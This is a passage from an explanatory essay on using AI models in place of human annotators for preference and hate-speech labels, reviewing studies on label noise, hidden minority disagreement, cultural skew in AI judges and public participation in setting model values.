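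The developers checked these scores by having Qwen3-32B make a good answer progressively worse and testing whether the scores fell. This can show that the judge detects bad answers. The residents approved the principles, but applying them is the difficult part, and the check can't show whether Swiss people would agree with the judge's scores when two well-written answers take different sides on, say, assisted suicide.

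Some developers still use human labels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material used after the initial training, as does the training-data summary that Google (2026) published in July. Other developers combine human and model labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes using trusted human labels to guide models that label far more preference pairs. For uncontroversial topics, the Apertus team used a reward model trained on 26 million such pairs.

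It is hard to say how common each practice is. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documents for six model families from five companies. Developers increasingly relied on model-generated data and disclosed little about how they selected and trained human annotators or about their backgrounds. The documents often left it unclear who had chosen the values the labels were supposed to represent.

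### Dissenters, reasons and independent mistakes

When researchers keep each person's label, others can later check who disagreed, as Prabhakaran's team did. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Label from Somewhere* that merging different views into one training signal removes any record of who held which view and why. A model's label has no such record because no member of any group gave an opinion.

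A model can give reasons for its labels, as GPT-4 did for every score in UltraFeedback. But these reasons all come from one model, and leading models differ less than people do in the principles they cite. The judge in *Apertus* gave no reasons because it was prompted to answer with only a number, so if a score seems unfair to one side of a controversy, nobody can check which part of the charter led to it.

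Replacing people with a model also changes the kind of mistakes in the data. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the opposite. If three people each mislabel 20% of items independently, the majority label is wrong on 10.4% of items (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If a model mislabels 20% of items and makes the same mistakes on every run, the majority label from three runs is still wrong on 20%.

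Human mistakes are rarely fully independent either, so it matters whether people's shared mistakes are fewer than the model's, which depends on who the people are.

### How a perfect score hides disagreement

Developers usually validate a model annotator by comparing its labels with the majority's. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and a minority group's usual label differs from the overall majority's on 150 of them. A model that always matches the overall majority scores 100% on this test, but it would score 85% if it were compared with the minority group's usual labels.

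Even with a seemingly respectable 85%, the 150 items may all concern one subject, such as jokes about that minority. The model would then never give the minority's label on those jokes. Checking more items would not reveal the problem, because every disputed item counts as correct.

Choosing the model that best matches the majority labels makes the problem worse. A model that gave the minority's label on the 150 items where the groups disagree, and the shared label on the other 850, would score only 85%, and the developer would reject it. A company that drops annotators who match fewer than 90% of the majority labels would likewise drop someone who labels exactly as the minority usually does.

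Reporting each group's score separately fixes this, provided that there are enough labels from each group. Most preference datasets don't have them.

### Preferences that the candidate answers leave out

Human annotators can only choose among the answers they see, and models usually write those answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this limits what a dataset can record. The study, mostly by researchers at Meta, introduced a preference dataset called Community Alignment.

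The study began with a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel, participants chose among four answers: a standard one from Meta's Llama and three model-written ones that the team had selected to express different values. Separately, 21 models wrote their own answers to the same requests. The main results concern the same two dimensions as the cultural map discussed earlier, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression.

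People in every country were spread across both dimensions, with the middle of the distribution near "balanced". The models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, and their range included only 41% of people's scores. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models' answers were more traditional in Hindi.

The direction of this result is more reliable than the exact figure. Each person's score on a dimension rests on about seven choices, if the requests were divided evenly between the two dimensions. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who picked at random among the team's three answers would get scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so people with identical tastes would still get somewhat different scores. People also chose among answers that the team had selected to differ, while the 21 models answered freely. Neither problem explains why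 all 21 models ended up on the same side.

Zhang and Milli's team give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, a religious annotator has to choose the best secular reply, and the dataset records a preference for it.

This probably happens often. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets had at least one answer expressing traditional values, and 30% had at least one expressing survival values. An answer with a 4% chance of appearing on each attempt would appear in about 15% of sets of four.

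The remedy is to ask one model for all four answers at once and tell it to make them represent diverse values. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the figures to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. Like verbalized sampling, it recovers variety that the model has learned but rarely produces.

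To test whether the variety matters for training, the team used GPT-4o as a simulated annotator that always picked the answer closer to one set of values, such as traditional ones, and fine-tuned Llama models on its choices. With ordinary candidate answers, even ones from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models barely moved towards the chosen values. With the more varied answers from a single model, they beat the original models in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

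The test shows that even a very consistent preference has little effect on the trained model when the candidate answers are too alike. Recruiting a more diverse group of annotators would not solve that problem. The test doesn't show that a traditional user would like the trained model better, because the same GPT-4o judge chose the training answers and scored the results.

The published dataset has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which makes disagreement visible. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in their own words.

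### Classifiers trained on model labels

In one test on hate speech, software trained on model labels mostly performed better than software trained on human labels, which suggests that the model labels had not lost much useful information. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, collected comments from the TikTok accounts of German political parties and trained four small classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants, using one set of labels from crowd workers and another from GPT-5.2.

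Of the four classifiers trained on 3,800 of GPT-5.2's labels, one did better than its counterpart trained on 3,800 human labels, and the other three did about equally well. When trained on all 24,774 of GPT-5.2's labels, three of the four beat the versions trained on human labels, by 0.024 to 0.045 on macro-F1. The larger set cost $28, and the 3,800 human labels cost $316. The ranking stayed the same when Hakimi's team scored the classifiers against estimates that accounted for disagreement among the annotators.

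The human training labels were noisy because only one person labelled each comment, while at least three people labelled each comment in the test set. This is normal practice, and many projects could afford no more, so the comparison is fair. The result is strong evidence that cheap model labels can be better than single human labels for training a model to predict the majority label.

But all the human labels came from six people, who were mostly white and all lived in Germany. The study therefore can't show which classifier better matches the views of the immigrants the comments are about.

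The errors also followed a pattern that was hard to see in the overall scores because it involved few comments. All four versions of the model labels, produced by GPT-5.2 and an open Qwen model, flagged comments about border control as hostile more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. Since both models made this error, using a second model would not have removed it. People who want stricter border controls but are not hostile to immigrants have reason to object.

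Splitting the question in two removed some of the other errors. When asked for a single overall judgment, GPT-5.2 flagged 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition. When asked separately whether a comment referred to immigration and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively, it flagged 34%, almost the same as people did.

Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Those trained on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels made 11% to 30% of their errors with confidence above 0.90, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels. This matters for moderation systems that send only uncertain cases to a person. Some of the difference may be due to training set size, because the GPT-5.2 set was more than six times as large.

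*The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) reports worse results from trying to replace individual annotators. The study used Llama 2, a 2023 model, to label tweets about Brexit and conversations with chatbots, with personas based on the original annotators. The six people who labelled the tweets were three Muslims or immigrants and three researchers with a Western background. Their agreement score was 0.35, while the personas scored between 0.55 and 0.81.

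For the chatbot conversations, the agreement score was 0.65 for people and between 0.60 and 0.93 for the personas, which agreed slightly less than people did only at the highest temperature. Classifiers trained on the personas' labels did worse when Sarumi's team tested them on human labels. In one version of the tweet test, the persona of a Muslim migrant was most similar to two annotators from the Western group.

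The study is weaker evidence than it first appears. Its example prompt for the tweets has the model judge whether a statement expresses hate towards Brexit, while the human annotators looked for hate speech in tweets about Brexit and immigration, so some of the mismatch may come from the different question. The study also used a model several generations older than GPT-5.2.

The two results are compatible. Hakimi and colleagues tested how well classifiers predict what most annotators say, and having many consistent labels helps with that. Sarumi and colleagues tried to preserve what each annotator says, which requires the differences between annotators that consistent labels leave out.

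### When the judge leans towards one culture

A model that judges other models' answers can introduce its own cultural skew into their training. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured such a skew with 626 images of food, clothing and buildings associated with the United States or mainland China. Five American and five Chinese annotators answered a question about each image, such as how appealing food from a convenience store looks, on a five-point scale. Six models that can read images, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did the same.

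Annotators from the same country mostly agreed with each other, but the two countries' average ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.12). The models' ratings were closer to the Chinese average (off by 1.03 points) than to the American average (off by 1.37). This was true of models from both countries, although Chinese models leaned slightly further towards the Chinese ratings.

The models' ratings were closer to the Chinese ratings than to the American ones, which is surprising because most studies of text have found a Western lean. This result depends heavily on the choice of images. The models rarely gave a 1 or a 2, which brought them closer to whichever group gave higher ratings, and on most of the disputed images that was the Chinese group. For American images, the models were slightly closer to the American ratings. Telling the models to answer as Americans reduced the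 Chinese lean, but most models still had it.

Lee and Sharma's team argue that such a lean will spread when developers use a judge's scores to train other models. This is plausible, since the trained model learns to produce whatever scores well, but they did not train a model to test it. Their advice to report how well a judge matches each group separately is sound either way, because a single average hides which group the judge matches.

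Some of the skew comes from the base model, so human labels would not remove all of it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Google's Gemma favoured different values. The differences persisted when the researchers trained new reward models on the same preference data. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models also share many of the social biases of ordinary language models.

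### How much human labels preserved in the first place

The loss from switching to model labels depends on what the human labels contained, which was often not much. The paper introducing the Community Alignment dataset compares it with an older, widely used preference dataset from Anthropic. The Anthropic dataset's 169,352 comparisons came from 115 people, were entirely in English, and had one annotator per prompt. The annotators were not balanced by age, gender or ethnicity, and the published data doesn't show who made which choice.

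Other annotator pools were narrow too, such as the undergraduates who labeled the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus and CREHate's South African annotators, who were mostly young. Majority voting then removes much of any dissent within these pools. Replacing the resulting labels with a model's therefore loses less than replacing labels from an ideal panel would.

Human answers can also be unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often make up an answer on the spot when a question concerns values they haven't thought about. In two preference datasets, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

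This weakens the case for treating every human label as a considered opinion. It also shows that the rule for excluding people matters a lot, because someone who is torn about a question may answer it differently on different days, and a filter for inconsistency will exclude that person as careless.

Hakimi's team note that model labels also spare workers from reading abuse for hours and let researchers quickly relabel everything when the guidelines change. Neither advantage requires giving up human labels completely. Human labels remain useful for finding the items that divide people, as Ni and colleagues found for both emotions and hate speech.

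### Recording where an annotator stands

Arzberger and colleagues argue that knowing an annotator's age, gender and nationality isn't enough, because the parts of a person's background that matter vary from one judgment to another. Being a parent may affect how someone reads a story about school discipline but not one about rent. They therefore asked 30 crowd workers to judge whether short texts were fair, say which parts of their background had mattered, highlight the words that influenced them and explain their reasoning. They also interviewed five of the workers.

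The workers gave detailed reasons and often admitted the limits of what they knew. Some tried to imagine how a person in a different position would read the text. A single label leaves out this information, which a later team could use to distinguish a disagreement about values from a misunderstanding.

The method costs about £2.40 per judgment, nearly 40 times what Hakimi's team paid per human label, because participants earned £9 an hour and took 32 minutes on average to make two judgments. Participants also had to disclose personal and sometimes painful experiences. Some changed their views while explaining them, so their labels may differ from those they would have given quickly.

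Arzberger's team did not train a model on the results, so it is unknown whether the extra information would improve one. They recommend collecting this information selectively. Items on which groups disagree would be a sensible place to start, since a long explanation adds little where nearly everyone gives the same label.

### Participation and the chance to object

Even if a model could predict a minority's labels perfectly, members of that minority would have no part in deciding how a chatbot talks about them, and no way to correct the prediction if their views changed. Whether this matters depends on what the label is used for. Few people would care who labelled a comment as being about football, but a group has a stronger claim to be heard when the label determines what counts as an insult to it.

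Ordinary crowd work gives people little power. An annotator paid by the item usually can't change the guidelines, and most people affected by a chatbot never label anything. A written constitution of principles is an improvement in one respect, because anyone can read it and object to a principle. Bai and colleagues make this argument, noting that nobody can summarize the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels. They also admit that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and say that a wider group should redevelop them.

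Developers have since consulted more people. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback on its 2026 constitution. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how the company's models should behave. Respondents mostly agreed with OpenAI's written rules, and the company changed some of the rules they disagreed with. OpenAI also released CoVal, a dataset in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked answers and proposed their own criteria for judging them.

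These consultations give people some influence over the rules, but much less over how a model applies them. In the Swiss survey, 98.9% of those who took a side agreed that a chatbot should prevent harm. A Muslim and an atheist could both be among them and still disagree about whether a joke about a prophet is harmful. To contest the label on that joke, they would need to know that a model had labelled it, see the reason, and reach someone at the company who could change the label.
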